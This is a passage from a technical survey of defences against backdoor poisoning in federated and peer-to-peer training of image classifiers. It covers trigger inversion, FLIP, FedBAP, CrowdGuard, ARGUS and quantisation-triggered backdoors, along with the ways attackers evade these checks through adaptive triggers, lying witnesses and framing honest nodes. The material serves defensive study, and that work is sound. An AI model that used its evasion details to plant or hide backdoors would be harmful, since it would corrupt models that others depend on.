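The median size is 93, and the median distance from it is 9. As in FedMAST, the score is a mask's size minus the median, divided by 1.4826 × 9. Neural Cleanse treats a class as suspicious if its mask scores below −2, so the node would flag only "speed limit". Every mask in the table redirects nearly all the new images, so the node couldn't have identified the backdoor from the success rate alone.

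This search is expensive, at about six times the work of a local epoch for three neighbours in the earlier example.

### What the search misses, and what it wrongly finds

The search looks for a small patch that works on ordinary images, so it tends to miss other kinds of backdoor. If the trigger is a faint tint over the whole picture, its mask may be at least as large as those of the honest classes, and the size penalty steers the search away from it. A fixed patch also can't reproduce a natural trigger such as the green cars. The Southwest Airlines backdoor responds to a kind of photograph that the node probably doesn't have, and stamping patches on the node's other images may never activate it.

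A backdoor can also be limited to one source class. Suppose the yellow square changes the answer only on stop signs. A search for one pattern that redirects every class to "speed limit" will find a mask of ordinary size and miss the backdoor. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately would expose it, but ten classes make 90 pairs, and the node needs images of the affected source class.

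False alarms arise because some classes are naturally close together. If nearly all of a node's images are 30 km/h signs, changing a few pixels may be enough to make the model classify them as 80 km/h signs, since the two differ in only one digit. If the node had a wider mix of signs, the same target would require a larger mask. People can't easily guess which classes are close. For example, according to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary models separate turtles from birds less well than cats from dogs.

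Unequal numbers of images per class also distort the comparison. Node A in the earlier table has 270 stop signs, 20 speed limits and 10 warnings, so the search for "stop" redirects only 30 images, while the search for "speed limit" redirects 280. The mask for "stop" may be smaller for that reason alone. Using the same number of images from each available source class makes the masks more comparable, but limits node A to ten images per class.

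A node that rejects every flagged model will therefore also reject honest ones, which is one reason ARGUS has neighbours check one another's findings.

### FLIP: training against the patterns found

A node can stamp a suspicious pattern on its own clean images, keep the correct labels and train on them without first deciding whether the pattern is a planted trigger. If the pattern resembles a planted trigger, this training teaches the model to ignore the trigger. If nobody planted it, the node has wasted some work and perhaps lost a little accuracy, but it hasn't excluded any other node.

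In FLIP, each honest node first searches for one pattern per target class and records how hard each source class is to redirect. It then concentrates on the pairs of classes it expects to push furthest apart, and stores the distances for the next time the server selects it. If the node has more than five images of both classes, it searches in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has. Each training batch includes 64 stamped images in addition to the ordinary ones, which roughly doubles the training work if ordinary batches have 64 images, not counting the search.

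The server averages the updates as usual and doesn't need to have its own data or inspect individual updates. When the model is in use, FLIP also withholds any prediction with confidence below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on uneven data, with four of the ten nodes in each round compromised and small patches as triggers. The attack began after the model had converged and continued in every round. The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

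| Defence | Digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 98.7% | 100%, 80.4% | 84.7%, 77.8% |
| Confidence threshold only | 51.8%, 96.9% | 98.5%, 79.7% | 83.1%, 72.9% |
| Training on patterns only | 22.4%, 97.2% | 30.7%, 78.8% | 52.5%, 75.3% |
| Both (FLIP) | 1.9%, 96.6% | 17.7%, 73.0% | 22.9%, 71.3% |
| Krum | 0.1%, 97.6% | 20.0%, 73.2% | 18.8%, 40.3% |

FLIP needs both parts. On CIFAR-10, training against the patterns left the backdoor working on more than half of the triggered images, and the threshold then blocked more than half of the remaining attacks. A car that refuses to classify a sign still has to act, so the threshold is useful only if there is a safe fallback. The paper's claim that all existing defences fail in this setting is too strong, because Krum did better than FLIP on digits in both respects, although it ruined the model on CIFAR-10.

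Another experiment, in which each attacker attacked only once, shows that the defence works only with well-chosen patterns. Without a defence, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 80.5%. Training on randomly chosen patterns left it at about 81%, while training on FLIP's patterns reduced it to 7.8%. Training on the true trigger would have reduced it to 2.6%.

Attackers can also use the search. When they trained on patterns they had found with it, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed low, at 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 60.1%, and an attacker who can't plant a backdoor may be satisfied with reducing the model's accuracy.

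FLIP comes with a proof, but it guarantees less than the paper says. The proof covers one honest and one malicious node training a model with a single layer. Let $s_c$ be the amount by which the defence raises the model's score for class $c$ on a triggered input, and let $y$ be the attacker's class. With $L$ as the loss measured against the attacker's class, which the defender wants to increase, the bound is

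$$\min_c s_c - s_y \;\le\; L_{\text{with defence}} - L_{\text{without}}.$$

The smallest of the $s_c$ can't be larger than $s_y$, so the left side is never above zero. At best, the bound shows that the defence doesn't strengthen the backdoor. The bound also requires the node's pattern to be close enough to the real trigger, which the node can't check.

### Client-side patching

In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024), honest nodes search throughout training for small patterns that make the model mistake one class for another. For each source class, a node concentrates on the target class that is easiest to reach, which leaves ten pairs instead of 90. The node uses the patterns only after the last round, when it trains its copy of the final model on its clean images and on images stamped with the patterns but correctly labeled. Attackers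 never see the patched models, so they can't adjust their backdoor to them.

The tests used a small model with about 165,000 parameters, and 40% of the nodes were compromised. On uneven data, the patch reduced the success rate of an attack with enlarged updates from 99.1% to 6.4% on digits, and from 98.4% to 0.4% on clothing images. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on digits and 0.2 on clothing images. The distributed attack succeeded at most 4.2% of the time and Neurotoxin at most 0.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a maximum success rate of 3% for all attacks, but its tables show higher rates.

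Whether patching is worthwhile depends on the data. On even data, a server defence called LFighter stopped all three attacks completely. On uneven data, it let the enlarged and distributed attacks succeed at least 98% of the time. The paper gives no running times, and its results may not carry over to photographs and larger models.

### FL-WBC and LeadFL: disturbing what honest training leaves alone

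Honest training often fails to remove a backdoor even after the attacker has gone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, explain this by following the difference $\delta$ that an attack has made to the model's parameters (a different use of $\delta$ from the pattern above). With learning rate $\eta$, one honest training step changes it to approximately

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta,$$

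where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a single parameter with a Hessian of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, and after 20 steps about 1% is left. If the Hessian is zero, each step multiplies the difference by 1, and it stays in the model. An attack lasts when it changes the model in directions that don't affect the gradients on honest nodes' data.

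FL-WBC disturbs those directions. After each local training step, the node compares each parameter's latest change with its previous one. If the two are nearly equal, the gradient is barely changing, so the node adds a little random noise to that parameter. FL-WBC needs no trigger search and no data beyond the node's own training data. The node must store two earlier copies of the parameters, which take up 90 MB for a 45 MB model.

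In the tests, the attackers tried to make the model misclassify one or ten particular images without using triggers. They made up half of the participants in about one round in ten. With a single target image, FL-WBC removed the effect within one round on even data and within five on uneven data, and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Taking the median of the updates had not removed the effect after ten rounds.

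"Removed" means only that the model's confidence in the wrong answer fell below 50%, and with ten classes this can still be its most confident answer. Sun and colleagues say that the method extends easily to backdoors. Their formula does apply to backdoors, but the method has yet to be tested on them. Sun and colleagues also argue that attackers can't adapt because the noise is unpredictable. But an attacker may not need to predict it, because training the backdoor with similar noise could make it resistant.

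*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) adds a term to the local training loss instead of noise. It is designed for bursts, in which the number of compromised participants varies sharply from round to round, and is combined with existing server defences. It often reduced attack success from more than 75% to less than 10%, with a smaller loss of accuracy than other client-side defences. The paper describes the aim as "nullifying" the Hessian. By the formula above, however, an attack fades when $I - \eta H$ is close to zero, so a Hessian of zero would preserve it. An implementer should therefore work from the exact loss term.

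*FedDefender* (2023) also changes local training to support a server's screening. It combines distillation from the shared model with an update step meant to tolerate malicious models, and reports better robustness when used alongside a server defence.

### FedBAP: a shared mask and a much larger workload

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the search between the nodes and the server. Training runs normally for 100 rounds. Then every node, including those not selected for that round, searches for a mask for each target class and sends the server the smallest one that redirects at least 90% of its images. The server averages these masks and keeps the pixels that score 0.5 or more. Each node then searches within the resulting shared mask for a pattern that changes the model's internal outputs as much as possible.

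From that round on, each selected node first trains on its own images with this pattern added and their correct labels kept, then does its ordinary training. It also reports its loss on the patterned images. As the model learns to ignore the pattern, this loss falls and the training on these images has less effect, so the server adjusts a scaling factor to keep that training effective.

The nodes do most of this work. The mask search goes through all the local data 100 times for each class, which means five million image passes for 5,000 images and ten classes. By the earlier estimates, that takes about three days on a Raspberry Pi 5 and eight and a half hours on a Jetson Orin Nano. Yan and colleagues gave each node only about 500 images, so a node in their tests would need a tenth of that time. The search runs only once, but every later round adds ten passes through the stamped data to the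 two through the ordinary data. On the Pi, with 5,000 images, local training would take 72 minutes per round instead of 12.

The results are very good. In the tests below, 10% of the nodes were compromised and the CIFAR-10 data was uneven. LP poisons selected layers, as BC-Layers does. The figures are averages over the last 20 rounds, with the highest value in brackets.

| Attack | No defence | FLIP | FedBAP |
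|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.9% (99.4%) | 4.4% (15.8%) | 1.6% (2.5%) |
| LP | 91.3% (94.0%) | 8.6% (36.9%) | 2.3% (4.2%) |
| A3FL | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 2.4% (5.9%) |

A3FL optimises its trigger to survive attempts to unlearn it, which may be why FLIP did nothing against it. The results for LP show why a single measurement isn't enough. Under FLIP, the backdoor worked 8.6% of the time on average, but it worked more than a third of the time in at least one of the 20 rounds, and a node could have taken its final model from that round.

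Clean accuracy under BadNets was 90.0% with FedBAP and 85.8% without a defence. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to the stamped images, which they say make the model more robust. The extra training could also explain it, since FedBAP nodes make six times as many passes through their data. When the researchers removed the adaptive scaling, attack success returned to 97.3% but accuracy was still 89.5%, so the accuracy gain doesn't depend on removing the backdoor.

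The mask's position seems to matter more than the pattern inside it. Attack success was still only 2.3% with a random pattern in the common mask. This fits with FLIP failing when both the shape and the colours were random.

FedBAP's main weakness is that its strength needs tuning to the attack, which a defender doesn't know in advance. With 40% of the nodes compromised, the backdoor from A3FL returned during training unless the researchers tripled the scaling step, and quadrupling it noticeably reduced accuracy. The nodes also search for the mask only once, so an attacker could switch to a trigger elsewhere in the image after round 100.

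Compromised nodes could also interfere with the mask. If 40% of them submit empty masks, a pixel stays in the mask only if the honest nodes' masks average at least 0.83 at that pixel, instead of 0.5. They could also report false losses to change the scaling factor. The published tests don't include either kind of interference.

### One clean copy or a clean shared model

A node that patches its copy after training protects only itself, and nodes without the time or data to do the same keep using the backdoored model. FLIP, FL-WBC, LeadFL and FedBAP work during training, so the server averages the hardened updates into the shared model. This also benefits nodes that don't run the defence, but the server averages in the attackers' updates too.

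Cleaning during training doesn't last, because the server sends out a new shared model at the start of the next round and it replaces the copy the node has just cleaned. In peer-to-peer training, the node keeps part of its own model, but a compromised neighbour with a weight of 0.05 still restores a little of the backdoor each round. If a node needs a clean model to use, it should keep a separate copy and harden it after the last exchange.

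Zhang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues had every honest node apply their defences, so their results don't show what happens when only some do. A simple model gives an idea. Let $b$ be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, from 0 to 1. In each round, compromised nodes with a combined weight $a$ send models with strength 1. Honest nodes with a combined weight $h$ run the defence and halve the strength, and the others leave it unchanged. After averaging,

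$$b_{\text{new}} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,b + (1-a-h)\,b,$$

which settles at $b = a/(a + h/2)$. The table assumes that 10% of the nodes are compromised. For the last column, the attackers stop and leave the strength unchanged from then on.

| Honest nodes running the defence | Strength during the attack | Share of it left ten rounds after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | Under 1% |
| Half | 0.31 | 8% |
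| A quarter | 0.47 | 30% |
| A tenth | 0.69 | 63% |
| None | 1.00 | 100% |

Partial adoption helps, but mostly after the attack has ended. The figures measure the backdoor's strength, not the attack success rate, which can stay high until the strength falls below some level and then drop quickly. The last row is pessimistic for common triggers, because honest training may dilute the backdoor without any defence. Because of this dilution, Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose an attack that combines several versions of a trigger to make the backdoor last longer.

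The model also assumes updates of ordinary size. Local hardening can't stop an attacker from replacing the shared model with one scaled-up update, so the server still needs norm clipping.

### Keeping part of the model local

A node can also keep part of its model local. In one form of personalisation, all nodes share the early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and each node trains its own last layer. The aim is usually to fit the model to the node's own data, but this also keeps attackers' parameters out of the node's last layer, so a backdoor that depends on that layer can't spread.

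A backdoor in the shared layers can still cause errors when the node trains its own last layer. Suppose the shared layers reduce each sign to two numbers, one for how much it looks like a stop sign and one for how much it looks like a speed limit sign. An ordinary stop sign gives (0.9, 0.1), and the last layer picks the class with the larger number. If an attacker trains the shared layers to give (0.1, 0.9) whenever there is a yellow square, the last layer will output "speed limit" even though it has not been tampered with. Training the last layer on clean images won't correct the error, because none of them has a yellow square.

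The successful attack on shared fragments in *BR-FEEL* suggests the same, but it is only indirect evidence about personalisation because the nodes may not all have kept the same layers private. LP raises a further problem, because an attacker who can find out which layers a backdoor depends on may also be able to build one that uses only the shared layers.

Recent work supports both sides. Molina-Coronado describes SARS, a 2024 defence that removes backdoors by aligning the shared model with a personal model trained on each honest node. But *Lurking in the Shadows* (2024), cited by Yan and colleagues, presents stealthy backdoor attacks on personalised federated learning. Yan and colleagues leave extending FedBAP to personalised systems for future work.

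Personalisation also reduces what a node learns from the others. Node A would have to train its last layer with only ten examples of warning signs, so it might misread many such signs even without an attack. A node that keeps layers private should still run trigger inversion on the complete model, shared and private layers combined, because that is the model it will use.

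## Combining the checks of several nodes

A node's own data is often not enough to show whether an attacker planted a suspicious pattern in a neighbour's model. Suppose node A, whose images are mostly stop signs, finds a small patch that makes node D's model classify them as warning signs. D's model may have a backdoor, or D may have trained it on many warning signs. If node B searches the same model with different images, it should find a planted trigger in the same place, because the trigger is part of the model. A false alarm depends partly on the images used in the search, so if A's patch is one, B will probably find a different pattern or none.

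Several nodes can also run more tests than a single node can. If a model reads 20 stop signs correctly, its true error rate on stop signs could still be as high as 14%. If ten nodes each run 20 independent tests without an error, that limit falls to 1.5%. However, compromised nodes can lie about their findings, and honest findings may reveal private data.

### BaFFLe: voting on the combined model

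In BaFFLe (2021), the server asks nodes to test the newly combined model on their own data and vote on it. If enough nodes vote against the model, the server discards it. This works under secure aggregation because no voter needs to see an individual update. But discarding the model also discards the round's honest updates, and the votes don't show which node sent the backdoor.

The quorum, the number of votes required to block a round, limits the effect of false votes. It must be larger than the number of lying voters, or they could block every round, and no larger than the number of honest voters, or they could not reject a backdoor by themselves. With ten voters, three of them lying, the quorum has to be between four and seven.

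In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2024) tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against a constrain-and-scale attack. They gave BaFFLe the warm-up it needs, 30 rounds without an attack, but the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. They attribute this to BaFFLe's reliance on the model's last layer, since an attacker will always try to make the final output look normal. Because they were testing a competitor to their own method, the result is weak evidence of how BaFFLe performs at its best.

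### CrowdGuard: inspecting every model in protected hardware

In CrowdGuard, nodes inspect the individual models layer by layer. Each node encrypts its trained model and sends it to a trusted execution environment, a type of protected hardware, on the server. The program running there sends all the models to similar protected programs on the nodes. Each program runs its node's own images through every model and returns a vote of "benign" or "suspicious" for each one. The server then averages the models that pass.

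For each image and layer, the program measures how far a model's output is from the current shared model's output. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for the node's own trained model, subtracts one, and squares the result while keeping its sign. If the distance for the node's own model is 0.2, a model at a distance of 0.3 gets a value of 0.25 and one at 0.6 gets a value of 4, so doubling the distance in this case multiplies the value by 16.

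The program averages these values for each class and condenses the averages into a single number per model. It then tests whether the numbers above the median are distributed differently from those below it. If so, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as suspicious and repeats the tests on the remaining models. Repeating the tests helps it find several different backdoors in the same round.

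A compromised node can feed its program misleading images, so the server can't trust every vote. A simple majority vote can also fail, since with 11 honest nodes and nine dishonest ones, one mistake by an honest node can produce a tie. The server therefore sorts the nodes' lists of votes into two clusters, keeps the larger one, and adopts the most common list in it. This works well if honest nodes agree about every model. But if 11 honest nodes each made a different mistake, no two of their lists would match, and two attackers who submitted the same nearly correct list could decide the outcome.

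In the main test, nine of 20 nodes sent backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10. CrowdGuard rejected all nine and kept all 11 honest models. Attack success fell from 80% to zero, and clean accuracy was 62%, the same as without an attack. The method was just as accurate with 49 of 100 nodes compromised and when ten nodes each held images of a different class. It failed only in the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model, though the backdoor did not work. The main comparison covers a single round, so it doesn't show whether occasional errors would add up over hundreds of rounds.

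Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in protected hardware on a server processor and 12.8 seconds on an unprotected GPU. Traffic is a bigger obstacle for an edge node, because receiving 19 other models of 45 MB each takes more than 11 minutes per round at 10 Mbit/s. Rieger and colleagues mainly had in mind institutions such as hospitals, which can afford powerful machines. If only some nodes have protected hardware, the server can have only those nodes vote, but they may not have an honest majority even if the whole network does.

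### ARGUS: comparing the triggers that neighbours find

ARGUS, the defence from Biswas and colleagues, needs neither a server nor protected hardware. In each round, a node deals with each neighbour's model as follows:

1. It runs a short trigger inversion on the model, with at most one clean image per class. If the best pattern redirects more than half of these images to one class, the node flags the model.
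2. It asks the sender's other neighbours, who received the same model, what they found. Each replies with its own pattern or answers "not suspicious".
3. It rejects the model if enough of the replies contain a pattern similar to its own. In most of the tests, one such reply was enough.
4. After two rejections in a row, it treats the sender as suspected and refuses its models by default.
5. If the checks confirm at least one more rejection in the next three rounds, it ejects the sender permanently. Otherwise it trusts the sender again.

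To compare two patterns $a$ and $b$, the node keeps the strongest 5% of the pixels in each, which is 51 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. It then computes their structural similarity, a measure from image processing, in a small window around every pixel:

$$\frac{2\,\bar a\,\bar b + k_1}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)+k_2}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)+k_2}.$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the patterns' mean strengths in the window, and var and cov denote the variance and covariance there. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The node averages the result over all windows. Identical patterns score 1.

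Biswas and colleagues set the threshold before training by simulating 10,000 pairs of unrelated, smooth random patterns. They set it at the score that 99% of the pairs fall below, which is 0.42 for CIFAR-10, 0.51 for FEMNIST and 0.15 for TinyImageNet. This takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

The measure can rate two compact patterns as similar even if they are far apart, because the formula also gives a score of 1 to any window that is empty in both. For example, two squares of 7 by 7 pixels in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image would score about 0.72. The score therefore depends only partly on whether the patterns are in the same place, and also on whether both are compact. To correct for this, an implementer could leave out the windows that are empty in both patterns and simulate the threshold again.

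### Results with two attackers among 16 nodes

In the main test, each node had three neighbours and the trigger was a small square in the bottom-right corner. The two attackers also gave false answers as witnesses, calling each other's models "not suspicious" and sending random patterns when asked about honest nodes. Each table cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

| Data | No defence | Multi-Krum | ARGUS |
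|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 72.4%, 43.2% | 15.1%, 47.4% | 1.7%, 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.25 | 78.0%, 35.3% | 17.8%, 41.5% | 6.9%, 45.6% |
| FEMNIST | 99.8%, 69.4% | 0.0%, 73.2% | 0.0%, 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9%, 28.3% | 0.0%, 37.3% | 0.0%, 43.3% |

ARGUS stayed within five percentage points of the clean accuracy that nodes would reach if they rejected all the attackers' models and no others. It outperformed Multi-Krum on uneven data. On even CIFAR-10 data, both reached 65.0% clean accuracy, but Multi-Krum had the lower attack success rate, at 0.1% against 1.6% for ARGUS. The attackers ignored their neighbours' models to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted away from the honest ones and became easier for Multi-Krum to filter out.

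Cross-checking with neighbours makes ARGUS usable. In the CIFAR-10 test with more uneven data, nodes that relied on local trigger inversion alone rejected 82% of all updates, and their clean accuracy was 13 points below that of the ideal defence. Cross-checking cut the rejections to 14%, about what the ideal defence would reject. When the data was evenly distributed, local inversion alone still rejected 43.5% of updates.

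Errors in the similarity threshold can do more harm than Biswas and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust to moderate errors. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.57 increased attack success only from 2.9% to 5.7%, but raising it to 0.72 increased attack success to 47.7%. Lowering the threshold from 0.42 to 0.27 cut clean accuracy from 54.2% to 44.1%.

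Across eight trigger shapes, nodes wrongly rejected between 27% and 40% of honest updates on FEMNIST, but at most 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Biswas and colleagues point out that unrelated patterns are more similar on FEMNIST, but the higher threshold should already allow for that. The simulation treats the false patterns that different nodes find as independent, but in handwritten characters they probably are not.

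False rejections matter because ejection is permanent. If a node wrongly rejects an honest neighbour in 30% of rounds, independently each time, it will eject that neighbour after about 25 rounds on average. The published rate may include updates that nodes refused after an ejection. If so, the error rate of a single check is lower, but nodes must have cut many honest links. Clean accuracy hardly fell in these tests, but it could fall much more in a network where only one node has examples of some class.

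### Attackers who adapt, and missing witnesses

An attacker could try to make its neighbours find different patterns. In one test, the attackers moved their trigger to a random position within a 16-by-16-pixel region every round. This weakened the attack, which succeeded 49.7% of the time without a defence and 1.7% of the time with ARGUS. Nodes caught 72.9% of the malicious updates, compared with 82.8% for a fixed trigger. On CIFAR-10, fixed triggers in other places or shapes succeeded more often against ARGUS, at 13.1% for a cross in the centre and 12.1% for two separate lines.

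A sender could also give each neighbour a different model with a different trigger. Biswas and colleagues propose that nodes attach a hash, a short fingerprint of the model they received, to each question and reply. Different hashes would then expose the sender. But a lying witness could report a false hash to make an honest sender look guilty. If senders signed their hashes, two different hashes signed by the same sender for the same round would show that the sender was at fault.

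ARGUS fails locally when an attacker has too few honest neighbours to confirm each other's checks. In a test with four attackers, node 3 was the only honest neighbour of one of them, so no other node could confirm the result of its check. Attack success reached 15.8% at node 3, compared with an average of 5.4%. Node 3's honest neighbours could still detect the backdoor in its model, so the backdoor did not spread further. However, a node infected by an attacker may itself be permanently ejected. The damage was worse on the ring described earlier, where two attackers were adjacent.

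Like other searches for small patches, ARGUS misses natural triggers such as the green cars, and structural similarity couldn't compare such triggers anyway.

### What ARGUS costs

Exchanging patterns adds almost no traffic. A node sent 59.32 MB per round on CIFAR-10 with ARGUS and 59.25 MB without it. The search, however, makes each round much longer. On a data-centre GPU, the time per round rose from 21.1 to 77.4 seconds on FEMNIST and from 32.5 to 291.6 seconds on TinyImageNet.

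Cross-checking makes a short search acceptable because the neighbours filter out most of its false alarms. ARGUS uses five refinement steps per class on CIFAR-10, plus an initial calculation. For three neighbours, ten classes and ten images, this comes to about 3 × 10 × 6 × 10 = 1,800 passes, instead of the 30,000 in the earlier example. A Raspberry Pi 5 would need about a minute and a half to run these passes on a ResNet-18, or about five minutes with ten neighbours.

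The estimate is much higher for tasks with many classes. Each extra class adds both a search and a test image, so the work grows with the square of the number of classes. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet and three refinement steps, the same node would need about 480,000 passes, or seven hours per round, even if the images were as small as CIFAR-10's. Biswas and colleagues suggest that once a node finds a suspicious pattern in a class, it concentrate on that class and only spot-check the others, but they haven't tested this.

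### How many witnesses are enough

Suppose a sender plants a backdoor and four honest witnesses each recover a matching trigger with probability 0.8, independently of one another. The probability of at least two confirmations is

$$1 - 0.2^4 - 4 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.2^3 \approx 0.973.$$

A quorum of two would therefore confirm the backdoor about 97% of the time. However, the node asks witnesses only after its own search flags the model. If that search also succeeds with probability 0.8, the overall chance of confirmation is about 78% per round, and adding witnesses could not raise it above 80%. Temporary suspicion helps because the node then refuses the sender's models even in rounds when its own search misses the trigger.

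The witnesses' errors may not be independent, because they all search the same model. Suppose three quarters of triggers are easy and the rest are hard, and each witness finds an easy trigger 95% of the time and a hard one 35% of the time. The average detection rate per witness is still 80%, but the chance of two confirmations falls to 86%. For hard triggers it is 44%, and attackers can use a hard trigger every time because they choose their own.

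Lying witnesses can hide a backdoor or frame an honest node. In the table, they deny every real backdoor, and when the node wrongly flags an honest sender, they always produce a matching pattern. Honest witnesses match such a false alarm by chance 1% of the time.

| Liars among four witnesses | Quorum of two: backdoor confirmed | Quorum of two: honest sender rejected | Quorum of three: backdoor confirmed | Quorum of three: honest sender rejected |
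|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | Under 0.1% | 82% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 3% | 51% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 2% |

As in BaFFLe, the quorum has to be larger than the number of neighbours that send false reports and no larger than the number that report honestly. If two of four neighbours send false reports, no quorum meets both conditions. A suitable quorum is easier to find with more neighbours. If a sender has nine other neighbours and three of them send false reports, a quorum of four still confirms the backdoor about 90% of the time.

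Biswas and colleagues also found that a high quorum can weaken detection. When they required three confirmations in a fully connected network of eight nodes, four of them attackers, the nodes caught only 16.4% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was 26%.

A quorum of one, the setting in most of the ARGUS tests, is safe only if lying witnesses can't produce a matching pattern. The random patterns that liars sent in the tests rarely matched. But a liar could ask a node what pattern it had found in a sender's model, then send back a copy when the node asked about the same model. Since local searches flag most honest models on uneven data, this could get many honest nodes ejected. To prevent copying, nodes could exchange hashes of their patterns before revealing the patterns themselves.

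### Auditing from a few well-placed nodes

ARGUS has every honest node inspect its neighbours' models. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026), only some nodes, the defenders, do this, and the others protect themselves by giving the defenders' models more weight. Defenders do not share votes or patterns with other nodes.

A defender sends private test inputs, called probes, through each model it audits and calculates three scores. The first is high if the model gives a confident answer to meaningless input such as random noise. The second measures how much the answers change when the defender adds noise to the model's internal values, and the third measures whether a few neurons respond far more strongly than the rest. In the image test, this takes about 40 forward passes per model, which would take less than a second for a ResNet-18 on a Raspberry Pi 5. Attackers don't know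 the exact probes, but the paper's claim that this makes targeted evasion practically impossible is too strong, because the attackers in its tests disguised the direction and length of their updates, not how their models respond to probes.

The defender turns each score into a distance $z$ from the median of the audited models, divided by the median of those distances. It then computes a reward,

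$$r = e^{-(z_1+z_2+z_3)},$$

and moves the neighbour's trust score, which starts at 0.5, part of the way towards it. The defender uses only models whose senders have a trust score above 0.4. If it can't audit all its neighbours, it favours those with high trust, but also returns to those it hasn't checked for a while.

The published formula seems too strict. By definition, half of the audited models have a $z$ of at least 1 on any one score. A neighbour with a $z$ of 1 on all three scores gets a reward of 0.05, so its trust score would soon fall below 0.4 unless trust changes very slowly. An implementer should check the scaling before relying on the formula.

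Pan and Tang place defenders next to as many nodes as possible. In networks with hubs, they give priority to well-connected nodes and those on many short paths between others. They tested this with 20 nodes, four of them defenders, over 15 rounds of training. The two tasks were classifying sentences from medical abstracts and recognising traffic signs. The table shows attack success with 30% of the nodes compromised.

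| Task and network | No defence | Random placement | Chosen placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, hubs | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Medical text, equal numbers of links | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Traffic signs, hubs | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs, equal numbers of links | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Placement clearly matters most in networks with hubs. Where all nodes had the same number of links, random placement did slightly better on traffic signs at lower attack levels, with 4.1% against 4.9% when 10% of the nodes were compromised, and 4.7% against 7.9% at 20%. These are averages over only three runs, and results varied from run to run by about as much as the two placements differed.

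Much of the protection may come from the fixed weights. An ordinary node gives 50% of the weight to its own model, 45% to defenders and only 5% to its other neighbours. An attacker that isn't a defender therefore has little direct influence on it, whatever the audits find. But a compromised defender would have a great deal of influence, and Syros and colleagues showed that attackers have good reason to target well-connected nodes. The method also assumes that fewer than half of each defender's neighbours are malicious.

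### What shared findings reveal about private data

CrowdGuard sends every node's model to all the other nodes, so without protection a participant could try to reconstruct training data from the models. The trusted hardware is meant to prevent this by hiding the models from the machines' owners. Nodes also verify the server's program, because a dishonest server could send models designed to make a node's votes reveal information about its data.

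The hardware doesn't guarantee that the images a node supplies are genuine or that its votes are correct. Rieger and colleagues' threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which researchers have used to extract data from protected hardware. It also excludes attacks on the privacy of the combined model, which every node receives unencrypted.

Votes reveal little because each is a single yes or no per model. The patterns in ARGUS can reveal more, because the positions of 51 pixels among 1,024 can carry about 290 bits of information. ARGUS can recognise false alarms only because these alarms depend on each node's own images, so the patterns must contain some information about those images. If a node uses one image per class, a single private photograph may strongly influence the result.

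An attacker could exploit this by sending its neighbours a specially built model and having an accomplice ask what they found in it. The experiments on ARGUS measure detection and overhead, so it is unknown how much of an image an attacker could recover this way. Nodes could limit the leak by reporting only which of 16 squares of the image contains the pattern's centre, which takes four bits. But if false patterns were equally likely to fall in any square, two unrelated ones would match about 6% of the time instead of 1%, so nodes would need a higher quorum and more honest witnesses.

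## Checking the deployed model and removing a backdoor

Most of the checks described so far examine the model in the form that nodes train, usually with 32-bit parameters, but the device that uses the model may run a different version. To save memory and time, the device's operator may round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits (quantisation), delete the ones that seem to matter least (pruning), move some layers to a server, or let the model answer at an early layer. Each of these steps can change the model's answers, so a backdoor may become active only after one of them.

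### What rounding can change

Quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest value on a coarse grid. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.34 becomes 0.3. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compares two backdoored CIFAR-10 models. At 32 bits, both had a clean accuracy of about 83%, but the backdoor worked 94.9% of the time in one and was inactive in the other, so a test at full precision would have missed the second backdoor. At 8 bits, attack success was above 90% in both.

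Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a correction called QVec for backdoors of this kind. If $W$ stands for the original parameters and $Q(W)$ for the rounded ones, the defender computes

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\bigl(Q(W) - W\bigr)$$

and then quantises $W'$ instead of $W$. Rounding changes the parameter of 0.34 by −0.04, so the correction adds $0.04\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 0.25, the parameter passes 0.35 and rounds to 0.4. Parameters near the midpoint between two grid values switch first, which can break a backdoor that depends on a particular pattern of rounding.

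On a ResNet-18 at 8 bits, QVec cut the success rates of two attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 98% to 0.5% or less, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. It was weaker at 4 bits, where attacks on MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, still succeeded 9% to 18% of the time. The paper says the method needs no triggered samples, but its algorithm picks the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success among those that keep accuracy high enough. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that choice and may get worse results.

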